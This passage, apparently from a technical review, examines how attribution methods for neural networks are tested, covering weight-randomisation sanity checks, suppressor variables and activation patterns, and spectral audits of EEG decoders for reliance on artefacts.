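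These arguments are strong reasons not to assume that the method whose maps change most is the best. They are a weaker defence of Guided Backprop, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Its success in the blurring test is not conclusive either. Image networks often use edges, so a method that highlights edges could find influential patches without responding much to what a particular network had learned.

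Localisation tests, which score how well a map places its attributions on the labelled object, have a similar weakness. In Zimmermann and Loho (2026), *Hidden Monotonicity*, one version of Guided Backprop scored 0.632, compared with 0.554 for integrated gradients and 0.425 for random maps. A high score is useful if the network relies on the object, but if the network relies on a watermark in the corner, a map that highlights the object would hide the fault.

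### The choice of task

A map may also stay the same because of the test images. Most pictures of handwritten digits show a digit on an empty background, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, as there is nothing else in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the apparent fault in the method in the original experiments was due to this property of the task.

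They propose averaging over several tasks that could have used the same image:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S$ is the attribution map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained one. The probability is the chance that an image like $x$ came from task $t$. A method is insensitive to the model only if its maps stay the same across suitable tasks, including ones designed to separate trained from untrained networks.

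Yona and Greenfeld built three such tasks:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided Backprop's maps of intact digits now differed clearly from those of a random network.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object decided the label.
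- **Pairs of photographs.** They placed a photograph from one group of classes, such as espresso, beside one from another group, such as baboon. Only the first group determined the label. In their example, the maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both pictures.

The plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed. The last two tasks are also positive controls, because their design determines which object the network has to use. They are closer to the hidden watermark problem than the original digit test was, because each image contains both a relevant and an irrelevant object.

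The evidence is limited. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples and gave no similarity scores, and the network for the photograph pairs was only about 77% accurate. An object that fills half the image is also much easier to locate than a small tag. But their results do show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. They conclude that the randomisation test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

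An attribution method's sanity-check results depend on the model as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backprop, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They inspected maps of 15 detections and scored each combination of method and network by how much the maps changed when the weights were random. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and Guided Backprop only 1.

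Guided Backprop did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method removes no negative values and becomes the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a repeated checkerboard pattern in the maps, and SSIM scored the maps as similar even when the pattern had moved. A pass or failure therefore applies to a method on a particular network, and a single table of approved methods can mislead.

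### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the weight test to deal with noise and the order of the layers. Weber and Lapuschkin worked on both this paper and the earlier critique by Binder and colleagues.

| Version | Which layers become random | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | From the output down | The similarity of two maps at each step |
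| Smooth test | From the input up | The similarity of two maps, each averaged over 50 noisy copies of the input |
| Efficient test | All of them | The complexity of the maps before and after |

The smooth test averages the maps from 50 copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. Averaging cancels much of the random variation in a gradient map, which would otherwise make the map look more responsive to the weights. Starting the randomisation at the input layer also helps, because trained lower layers left in place would preserve much of the original pattern.

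Gradient and SmoothGrad maps did worse under this test, though SmoothGrad itself averages the gradient over noisy inputs. Guided Backprop hardly changed. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only part of the original ranking.

The efficient test avoids similarity measures altogether. It sorts the scores in a map into bins, calculates the share $p_i$ in each bin, and measures complexity by entropy:

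$$\xi(e)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map from the fully random network. Hedström and colleagues expect randomisation to raise the entropy of a good method's map, which makes $q$ positive. If 90% of the original scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and $q$ is about 3.3.

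This measure does not account for where the scores are. If the original map highlighted the forehead and the random network's map had the same scores at the back of the head, $q$ would be zero, even though a change in location matters most for finding an artefact. The result also depends on the number of bins and, in photographs, on the size of the object.

The efficient test changed the ranking considerably and put Guided Backprop above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method did best on every dataset and network. Random maps scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still scored slightly higher than LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad.

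Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves were. They made small changes to the inputs or weights, which should barely affect the results, and large changes, which should alter them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the data and methods, and the revised tests scored between 0.53 and 0.74. At least one revised test usually did better than the original, but often by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

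All the attribution methods they examined changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, so all of them passed in the weakest sense, but nobody has agreed how much change is enough. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, reports a check on 100 ImageNet images with every weight randomised. The correlation between the original and random maps was 0.278, and the areas the maps selected overlapped by only 4.2%. The maps clearly depend on the weights, but the remaining correlation could come from the images, the network's design or the method.

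A map can also fail to show changes inside the network. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes gradients or relevance take back through the layers. This comparison could distinguish trained networks from random ones even when their maps looked alike, because different routes can end at the same pixels. The comparison is useful for studying the attribution method, but someone who sees only the final map still cannot tell the two networks apart.

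### Recordings of the heart and brain

Most of these tests used photographs, and their results may not carry over to electrical recordings. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) examined 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients, each reduced to one typical heartbeat. They trained ten networks, starting from different random weights, to detect each of nine rhythms or conditions. For every condition, the average area under the ROC curve on new patients was above 0.95.

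Networks trained for the same task often produced different maps. For most methods, the average correlation between maps from retrained networks was 0.41 to 0.65. Guided GradCAM had the lowest, 0.29, and SmoothGrad the highest, 0.82.

Low agreement is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about a disease from a single map. It does not prove that the maps are wrong, because the networks may have learned different rules that work equally well. High agreement is also ambiguous, because a method that traced the ECG without using the network would produce identical maps every time.

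The weight randomisation test helps to separate these possibilities. Arends and colleagues ran it on one network trained to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, starting with the output layer. Within the first three steps, the network's performance dropped, and so did the correlation with the original maps for every method. The correlation ended near zero for most methods, but it fell more slowly and never reached zero for the gradient (which they call saliency), SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop. Some of SmoothGrad's high agreement between networks may therefore come from the ECG itself or the network's design.

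Even so, SmoothGrad was best at finding points that affected performance. The team replaced the highest-scoring 30% of each ECG in small steps, using values from neighbouring points with some added noise. The area under the curve fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, 0.65 for the gradient and two other methods, and 0.75 for most of the rest. It was still 0.92 for GradCAM, although its maps had lost nearly all their similarity after randomisation.

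Binder and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in photographs, though with different methods on each side. A map that changes completely when the weights are randomised can still fail to highlight the points that matter, while a map that keeps some of its structure can highlight them. The randomisation result comes from a single network for one condition, so it is weak evidence about how these methods behave on ECGs in general.

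The gradient passed the 2018 tests on images. But when Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal randomised the weights or the labels in tests on simulated EEG recordings, they found several methods unreliable, including the gradient. EEG researchers, who use the gradient more than any other attribution method, therefore cannot safely rely on its results with photographs. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* applies both tests to neuroimaging networks, which is the better practice.

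### What follows from failing or passing

If a method gives nearly the same maps for a trained network and a random one, for whatever reason, its maps cannot show whether the trained network learned a shortcut. In the digit example, a map that highlights the digit may be correct, but it would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing. A clear failure therefore rules out the method for finding shortcuts in that network and that kind of data, though it may still work elsewhere. Moderate similarity is not a clear failure, particularly when some layers still have their trained weights.

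Passing both tests establishes much less. A method could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and draw the resulting noise as its map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the method would pass both tests with excellent scores but locate an artefact only by luck. A more realistic method could respond to the weights in general but miss small watermarks or brief blinks.

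*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats an explanation's dependence on the model's weights as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but other aspects of faithfulness still need testing. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* warns that metrics for evaluating explanations often fail to establish whether a model is using a shortcut.

An analyst rarely needs to tell a trained network from a random one, but does need to tell a network that uses an artefact from one that performs well without it. The more relevant comparison is therefore with a clean control model, trained on data in which the artefact does not predict the label. Adebayo and other researchers switched to that comparison in 2022.

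## The objection from suppressors: weight without information about the label

A method can pass both randomisation tests and still mislead someone looking for a shortcut. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming, Benedict Clark and colleagues argue that this can happen even when an attribution map correctly describes the model's calculation. To be accurate, a model sometimes has to use a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the label but lets the model cancel noise in another feature. The map will then highlight the suppressor, and a reader may mistake it for a shortcut.

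The argument started in neuroimaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) objected to the habit of treating the electrodes or brain areas with the largest weights in a decoder as the ones most involved in a task. They give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who could cut in the wrong place by relying on the weights. The same weights might work well in a brain–computer interface, which only has to decode the signal accurately.

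### A decoder that cancels blinks

Suppose a central electrode records a brain signal $y$ mixed with a blink signal $n$, while a forehead electrode records only the blink:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The brain signal is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and blinks are equally common in both. The forehead electrode therefore says nothing about the class, and a decoder that had only this electrode would be right half the time. The central electrode alone is not much better. If $n$ is normally distributed with a variance of 4, the sign of $x_1$ gives the right answer in 69% of trials. But subtracting one electrode from the other removes the blink completely:

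$$x_1 - x_2 = y$$

This decoder is always right, and its weights are 1 for the central electrode and −1 for the forehead.

In a trial with $y = 1$ and $n = 3$, the centre electrode records 4 and the forehead electrode records 3. The gradient is 1 for the centre and −1 for the forehead, so gradient times input gives 4 and −3. LRP with a negligible $\epsilon$ and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same values. In a trial without a blink, all three methods give 1 and 0. The forehead therefore receives a nonzero attribution whenever the person blinks, and an analyst could easily conclude that the decoder is using blinks to predict the label when it is actually removing them.

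Real blinks are much larger at the forehead than at the centre of the head. If the forehead electrode recorded $5n$, its weight would shrink to −0.2 and a gradient map would look less alarming. Gradient times input would still give the electrode an attribution of −3, because the smaller weight multiplies a larger voltage.

Haufe and colleagues' first example has the same form, with a heartbeat as the unwanted signal. In their second, the two classes differ on average in only one of two channels. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the other has a correlation of about zero. The best linear decoder reaches a correlation of 0.92, but only by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

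The same problem arises with time courses. A decoder that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after. The period before the stimulus then gets a large weight, although it contains no response to the stimulus.

### From weights to activation patterns

A decoder is a backward model, in the terms of the 2013 paper. It starts from the recording $x$ and estimates the signal behind it, using a weight for each electrode:

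$$\hat s = w^\top x$$

A forward model goes in the other direction and describes how the signal appears in the recording:

$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon$$

The vector $a$ is the activation pattern. Each entry gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears at one electrode, so researchers can compare the pattern with what they know about the brain.

The pattern can be calculated from the weights if the remaining noise $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$ gives $\mathrm{Cov}(x,\hat s) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. Since $\hat s$ is $w^\top x$, the left side equals the covariance matrix of the recording, $\Sigma_x$, times the weights. The pattern is therefore

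$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

In the blink example, $y$ has a variance of 1 and $n$ a variance of 4. The central electrode's variance is 5, the forehead electrode's is 4, and their covariance is 4 because they share the blink:

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is $y$, with variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The forehead electrode has a value of zero, as it should in a map of where the decoded signal appears.

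This conversion is now a standard step in neuroimaging. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a methods guide, advises against interpreting the weights of backward models physiologically and points to a software function that converts them with one line of code. The guide recommends using the converted model only for interpretation, because it may predict new recordings poorly. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same formula to classifiers trained on brain scans.

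### The statistical association property

Wilming, Haufe and colleagues later turned the objection into a requirement that any attribution method can be tested against. A method has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the label:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $x_j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The requirement works in one direction only, so a method may give a score of zero to a feature associated with the label, because a model doesn't have to use all the information available.

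Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, checked common methods against this property. They used a problem with two features, only one of which contains the class signal. Both contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The weights of the best decoder have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

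In one of their illustrations, $c$ is 0.8 and the two variances are 0.8 and 0.5. The ratio is about −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Looking only at the highest-scoring features would not exclude the suppressor.

Gradients, integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around a single input. Activation patterns give it exactly zero, as does FIRM, which measures how the model's average output varies with each feature. The methods that succeed use the correlations in the training data. Most of those that fail use only the model and the input, and one cannot tell from the model alone whether a feature is associated with the label.

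Perturbation tests, which researchers often use to check attribution maps, can fail too. In the blink example, shuffling the forehead signal between trials makes the decoder subtract the wrong blink. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 64%, so a perturbation test would confirm that the forehead is important. Wilming and colleagues derive the same kind of result for shuffling a feature and for removing it.

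### A benchmark with a known answer

Formulas for two features might not carry over to larger problems. Wilming, Budding and colleagues had earlier built small images in which they knew which pixels were associated with the label (*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, 2021). Klaus-Robert Müller worked on both this study and the horse-classifier study, so the two sides of this dispute overlap.

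Each image had 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. The team made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfect at the highest strength.

The team scored how well the maps ranked pixels with the class signal above the others, using the area under the ROC curve (random maps score 0.5).

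| Methods | Result when the class signal was present |
|---|---|
| LIME and two permutation methods | Median levelled off at about 0.6 |
| SHAP, LRP and the related deep Taylor decomposition | Moderate |
| Activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution | Close to perfect at the highest signal strength |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend activation patterns to neural networks. LRP and the permutation methods assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained the class signal without the distractor.

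The benchmark counts a pixel as important if it is associated with the label, which helps explain why the top-ranked methods are those that estimate something very close to that association. Other methods would have ranked highest on a benchmark that counted every pixel with a substantial effect on the output. The study is good evidence that popular attribution methods do not measure association, but it can't establish that they should.

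PatternNet and PatternAttribution also had a weakness that the scores do not show. Their maps for a single image looked much like their average maps and barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these maps. Such a map would do little to explain why a network misclassified a particular trial.

### Nonlinear networks

The activation pattern formula needs one set of weights that applies to every input. A nonlinear network has no such set, because its gradient changes with the input. Covariance can also miss the relationship between a feature and the output altogether.

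Suppose a blink means "left" in the first half of a session and "right" in the second. Over the whole session, blinks are equally common in both classes, so they are not associated with the label, and neither is the time of the trial. But a network that detects both the blink and the slow drift of the EEG can predict the label every time. This would be a serious shortcut, yet a method with the statistical association property would have to assign zero attribution to both features.

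Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that examining features one at a time is insufficient when they interact, but considering features together reintroduces suppressors. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes adds 40 units to the reading on average, and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. A reading of 149 could come from a diabetic patient who ate 60 grams or from a healthy one who ate 160. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and carbohydrates appear as evidence against the disease in ordinary Shapley values (the basis of SHAP).

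Their proposed method uses a causal diagram. It calculates how informative a feature would be if someone set the other features to fixed values, and it gives the breakfast no importance. The result describes how the features relate to the disease, not how a particular trained network uses them. An auditor would also have to know how the artefact, the brain signal and the label are connected, which is partly what the audit is meant to find out.

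In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built a larger benchmark for nonlinear problems. Each dataset had 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks. They tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model and two kinds of neural network. In one task, the blocks could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In another, both shapes were always present, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so background pixels near a shape can act as suppressors.

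Most methods did worse with smoothed backgrounds, and no method was best throughout. A simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods on both of these tasks when the background was smoothed, although the networks classified at least 99.5% of the images correctly. PatternNet did well on the linear task and was best when both shapes were always present, but it was weak on most other nonlinear tasks.

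Suppressors may not explain the whole effect of smoothing. Clark and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in the task with moving shapes, where they had also made the shapes fainter, with a weight of 0.375 in the images with smoothed noise and 0.575 in those with independent noise. The fainter shapes alone could have made the maps worse.

A later method, PatternLocal, calculates a separate activation pattern for each input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, first fit a linear model around the input, as LIME does. They then apply the pattern formula to that model, using the training examples closest to the input. They illustrate it with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$:

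$$x_1 = s_1 + d,\qquad x_2 = s_2 - d,\qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, and the best classifier recovers this product as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. For an input with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -2$, the gradient of the product is (−2, 1, 3), so the suppressor $x_3$ has the steepest slope of the three. Its covariance with the local linear model is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d)\,(-2 - 1 + 3) = 0$$

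The local pattern therefore gives the suppressor no importance. This calculation assumes that the features vary together near the input as they do across the whole dataset. If the neighbourhood is very small, the distance weighting removes most of that shared variation, and the pattern becomes almost the same as the gradient.

PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the two nonlinear tasks described above, although edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on a smooth background. PatternLocal needs enough training examples near each input, and each position must represent roughly the same thing in every example. EEG electrodes stay in roughly the same place, but the timing of a brain response can vary from trial to trial. Gjølbye and colleagues regard the resulting maps as suggestive rather than definitive.

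### What problem should an explanation solve?

Disagreements about suppressors are hard to settle because most attribution methods specify a procedure but not what it is meant to measure. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that this makes it impossible to say when an explanation is wrong. LIME's inventors, for instance, did not define which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important.

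They describe three people who might want a model explained, each for a different reason:

- A regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects hiring decisions.
- A physician wants to know whether a clinical model depends on features with no biological relevance.
- A developer wants to know which features the model uses, in order to delete the rest.

A list of the features that affect the output would be enough for the developer but could mislead the regulator. A hiring model may give weight to sex because sex predicts the label in its training data. The weight may instead cancel out differences between men and women in another feature, which would make the model's decisions less dependent on sex.

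Haufe and colleagues want researchers to begin with what users need to know, state it as a mathematical problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They accept that nobody can prove a formal statement captures what users meant, so they recommend developing the statement with them. They treat the statistical association property as necessary for most purposes, but not sufficient. The example of blinks that change meaning halfway through a session suggests that even requiring this property is too strict for an audit.

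### The reply: the model does depend on the suppressor

Someone who uses gradients or LRP can answer that the map of the blink-cancelling decoder is correct. If the forehead value drops from 3 to 0 while the central value stays at 4, the output rises from 1 to 4, so the decoder is sensitive to the forehead electrode and a sensitivity map should show it. The LRP scores of 4 and −3 add up to the output of 1, and leaving out the −3 would misdescribe the calculation.

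Sensitivity also has practical consequences. If the forehead electrode came loose and recorded nothing, the decoder's accuracy would fall from 100% to 69%. If the cap shifted so that the electrode picked up only half of each blink, accuracy would fall to 84%. The activation pattern of (1, 0) shows neither risk, and an engineer would want to know about both.

The pattern can also highlight an electrode that the decoder ignores, so it can't be read as a list of what the decoder uses. Suppose a third electrode near the eye records half of $y$ plus some noise of its own, because people glance in a direction that depends on the class. The decoder already recovers $y$ perfectly from the other two electrodes and gives the third a weight of zero. The third electrode's entry in the pattern is still 0.5, because its signal varies with the output.

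Wilming and colleagues accept part of this reply in their benchmark study, agreeing that finding the inputs that strongly influence the output may be useful for studying a model's behaviour, including for debugging. They object that correlated features cannot change independently in real recordings. When a person blinks, both electrodes change by the same amount, and the decoder's output stays at $y$. Only an analyst editing one channel by hand, or an equipment fault, will produce the change that the gradient describes.

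Both sides are right about the decoder. Its output depends on the forehead electrode when the other electrode is held fixed, but not on whether the person blinks. The first claim follows from the formula alone, while the second also depends on how blinks reach the electrodes.

### What an auditor needs to know

Someone auditing a model for shortcuts wants to know whether its accuracy depends on a link between the artefact and the label. In *Feature salience*, a paper mainly about a watermark experiment, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain that a confounder links a feature to the label, and that a model using this link can fail when it changes. They add that a suppressor has no such link, and that using one often improves the model.

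The weights are not enough to tell these cases apart. One decoder in the table cancels blinks, as before. The other is used on people who glance in a direction that depends on the class, so the forehead electrode records $-y$ plus noise. The noise terms $n$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent, each with variance 4.

| | Decoder that cancels blinks | Decoder that uses glances |
|---|---|---|
| Central electrode | $y + n$ | $y + e_1$ |
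| Forehead electrode | $n$ | $-y + e_2$ |
| Best weights | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Activation pattern | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 76% |
| Accuracy with the forehead signal set to zero | 69% | 69% |
| Accuracy with blinks or glances balanced across the classes | 100% | 63% |

The two decoders have identical weights and gradients, but only the second relies on an artefact. Setting the forehead signal to zero is misleading here, because it does far more damage to the decoder without the shortcut. Removing the forehead electrode in response to the map would also make that decoder much worse. The forehead patterns in the LaBraM fist models could reflect either kind of use.

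The activation pattern does distinguish the two decoders. Wilming and colleagues suggest looking for features that are associated with the label and that a conventional attribution method also highlights. This would avoid flagging the blink-cancelling decoder, and it would also exclude the electrode near the eye that the decoder ignores.

The combination can still raise a false alarm, because real artefacts are rarely completely independent of the label. Suppose the forehead electrode also picks up a tenth of the class signal, so that $x_2 = n + 0.1y$. The electrode is now associated with the label, and a decoder that computes $x_1 - x_2$ is sensitive to it. But the decoder's output is $0.9y$, which always has the right sign, so its accuracy is 100%. Without the association, the output would be $y$ and the accuracy would be the same.

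A test for reliance has to weaken the link between the artefact and the label without changing how the artefact appears across the electrodes. Balancing blinks or glances between the classes does this, because it changes which trials are in the test set but not the recordings themselves.

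## The case for intervening on the signal

Balancing blinks between the classes works only if the dataset has suitable trials to choose from. If every participant glanced left on every left trial, no selection of trials will separate the glance from the label. Some researchers therefore change the signal itself. Since reliance is a claim about accuracy, they alter the artefact and measure accuracy again:

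$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on original data} - \text{accuracy on altered data}$$

A drop in accuracy after removing an artefact is informative only if some other effect of the editing did not cause it. The usual safeguard is a sham control, which passes the data through the same processing steps but leaves the tested information intact. If accuracy also falls after the sham, the original drop is weak evidence that the model relied on the artefact.

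### The spectral audit

*A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) applied this approach to a feature that runs through the whole recording. Any stretch of EEG can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its spectrum gives the strength of each. Strength falls roughly as $1/f$ as the frequency $f$ rises, which gives EEG spectra a broad slope. Narrow peaks sit on the slope at the frequencies of brain rhythms, such as alpha at around 10 Hz. Researchers tend to use the rhythms to explain what an EEG decoder has learned, but the slope also varies with alertness, age and illness, so a network could use it instead.

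The audit has these steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary recordings.
2. Fit a slope and a set of peaks to the spectrum of each test segment.
3. Split the segment into waves, each with an amplitude (its size) and a phase (where it is in its cycle).
4. Keep every phase and replace the amplitudes. The sham version puts the original amplitudes back, the slope-only version follows the fitted slope without peaks, and the flattened version divides the slope out.
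5. Add the waves together again and rescale each electrode's signal to its original overall size.
6. Measure the network's balanced accuracy on the original segments and on all three versions, without retraining it.

The fit treats the power $S$ at frequency $f$ as a straight line on logarithmic axes plus peaks:

$$\log_{10} S(f) = L(f) + \text{peaks}, \qquad L(f) = b - \chi \log_{10} f$$

Here $b$ sets the height of the line and $\chi$ its steepness. Power is the square of amplitude, so the slope's effect on amplitude is

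$$a(f) = 10^{\frac{1}{2}\left(L(f) - \bar L\right)}$$

where $\bar L$ is the average of $L$ over the frequencies in use. The flattened amplitude is the original amplitude divided by $a(f)$.

Suppose a signal has only three frequencies and $\chi$ is 2, so that the slope halves the amplitude each time the frequency doubles. Before the final rescaling, the versions are:

| | 5 Hz | 10 Hz | 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
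| Original and sham | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Slope factor $a(f)$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Slope only | 22.9 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Flattened | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The 10 Hz peak is gone from the slope-only version and easy to see in the flattened one.

Bindra and Panwar first tried the method on simulated spectra. Flattening the spectra reduced a classifier to chance performance when the classes differed only in slope, but it left usable information when they differed only in their peaks.

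### How much accuracy depended on the slope

They then audited networks on three tasks: telling wakefulness from sleep, normal from abnormal hospital recordings, and an imagined left fist from an imagined right one. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the networks.

| Task | Network | Original | Sham | Slope only | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake or sleep | EEGNet | 93.9% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 50.2% |
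| Wake or sleep | Deep4Net | 94.1% | 94.1% | 89.0% | 50.6% |
| Normal or abnormal | EEGNet | 80.4% | 80.4% | 57.8% | 70.7% |
| Normal or abnormal | Deep4Net | 81.6% | 81.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| Normal or abnormal | LaBraM | 78.6% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Normal or abnormal | BENDR | 78.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Left or right fist | EEGNet | 74.4% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 73.9% |
| Left or right fist | Deep4Net | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.4% | 69.2% |

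The sleep networks lost about 43 percentage points after flattening. On abnormal recordings, the three standard networks lost between 7.0 and 12.9 points, and six pretrained networks lost between 5.7 and 11.0. For imagined fist movements, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.0.

In the abnormality results, removing the slope lowered EEGNet's score by 9.7 points, so the network evidently used it. Removing everything in the amplitude spectrum except the slope lowered the score more, by 22.6 points.

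BENDR's results show why the sham is needed. Its accuracy fell to chance even on the sham, so its drop of 28.1 points, by far the largest among the pretrained networks, can't be attributed to the slope. Bindra and Panwar suggest that BENDR is unusually sensitive to small details that the conversion alters. But by their formula, the sham should return almost exactly the original signal, so a problem with centring, scaling or the software seems at least as likely.

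That same property limits what a successful sham can establish for the other networks. The sham rules out damage from taking the signal apart and reassembling it, but because its spectrum is ordinary, it cannot rule out damage from an unusual spectrum.

A better-matched control removes a different part of the signal. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether LaBraM and CBraMod, another pretrained network, represent which person a recording comes from. Removing the slope of the spectrum lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier that identified the person from the network's representation by 9 to 19 points. Removing the peaks by the same procedure made little difference. Removing the peaks does change the signal, but they are a smaller part of the spectrum than the slope, so the two edits are not equally severe. The result also suggests one way a network could recognise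 people when segments from the same person appear in both the training and test sets.

### A feature with no place on the scalp

An attribution map would be a poor way to discover that a network uses the slope. The map has one score for each electrode at each moment, while the slope is a relationship between slow and fast activity over several seconds. The slope is also present at every electrode, so the map can't highlight it in one place like the copyright tag in the horse photographs. If a network used the slope, the map might show relevance over the whole head or at whichever electrodes have the cleanest signal, and a reader could easily mistake the second pattern for evidence that the network relies on a particular brain region. Sorting the relevance by frequency would help a little, but high scores at low and high frequencies could also mean that the network uses two separate rhythms.

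Finding that a network relies on the slope does not show whether it has learned a shortcut. The patients with abnormal recordings were older than those with normal ones, and the slope changes with age, so the network might be estimating age. But illness can also change the slope, so the network might instead be using a real sign of disease.

To separate these possibilities, Bindra and Panwar paired each abnormal recording with a normal one from a person of the same sex and within five years of the same age, which gave 834 pairs for training and 87 for testing. Flattening now lowered accuracy by 8.7 points for EEGNet (9.7 before matching), 8.2 for ShallowFBCSPNet (7.0 before) and 21.3 for Deep4Net (12.9 before). Age therefore doesn't explain most of the effect. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval for EEGNet of 1.2 to 15.6 points. Accuracy on the original signals was four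 to six points lower in the matched data, perhaps because the models had been using age, or because they had less training data.

They also checked whether changes in the hospital's recordings over the years could be responsible. A linear classifier using only the spectra still lost 14.6 points from flattening when trained on recordings from 2009 to 2011 and tested on later ones, and 16.4 points the other way round.

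What remains after matching could be due to disease, medication, drowsiness or muscle tension. Muscle activity adds power at high frequencies, which makes the slope shallower. Bindra and Panwar accept that their method does not identify the slope's biological origin. They say the slope may be both a confound and a biomarker, so deleting it could make a clinical model worse.

### Removing artefacts before training

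Most interventions in EEG research are less exotic. Researchers remove eye, muscle or heart activity, train a decoder on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a decoder trained on the uncleaned data. The standard tool is independent component analysis (ICA), which describes the recording $x(t)$ as a sum of components. Each has a fixed scalp pattern $a_k$ and a time course $s_k(t)$ that is as independent of the others as possible. A person or a program picks out the components that look like artefacts, and subtracts them:

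$$x_{\text{clean}}(t) = x(t) - \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{artefacts}} a_k\, s_k(t)$$

Blanking out the forehead electrode made the earlier blink-cancelling decoder much less accurate. If ICA works perfectly, it removes the blink from both electrodes at once and leaves that decoder's accuracy at 100%.

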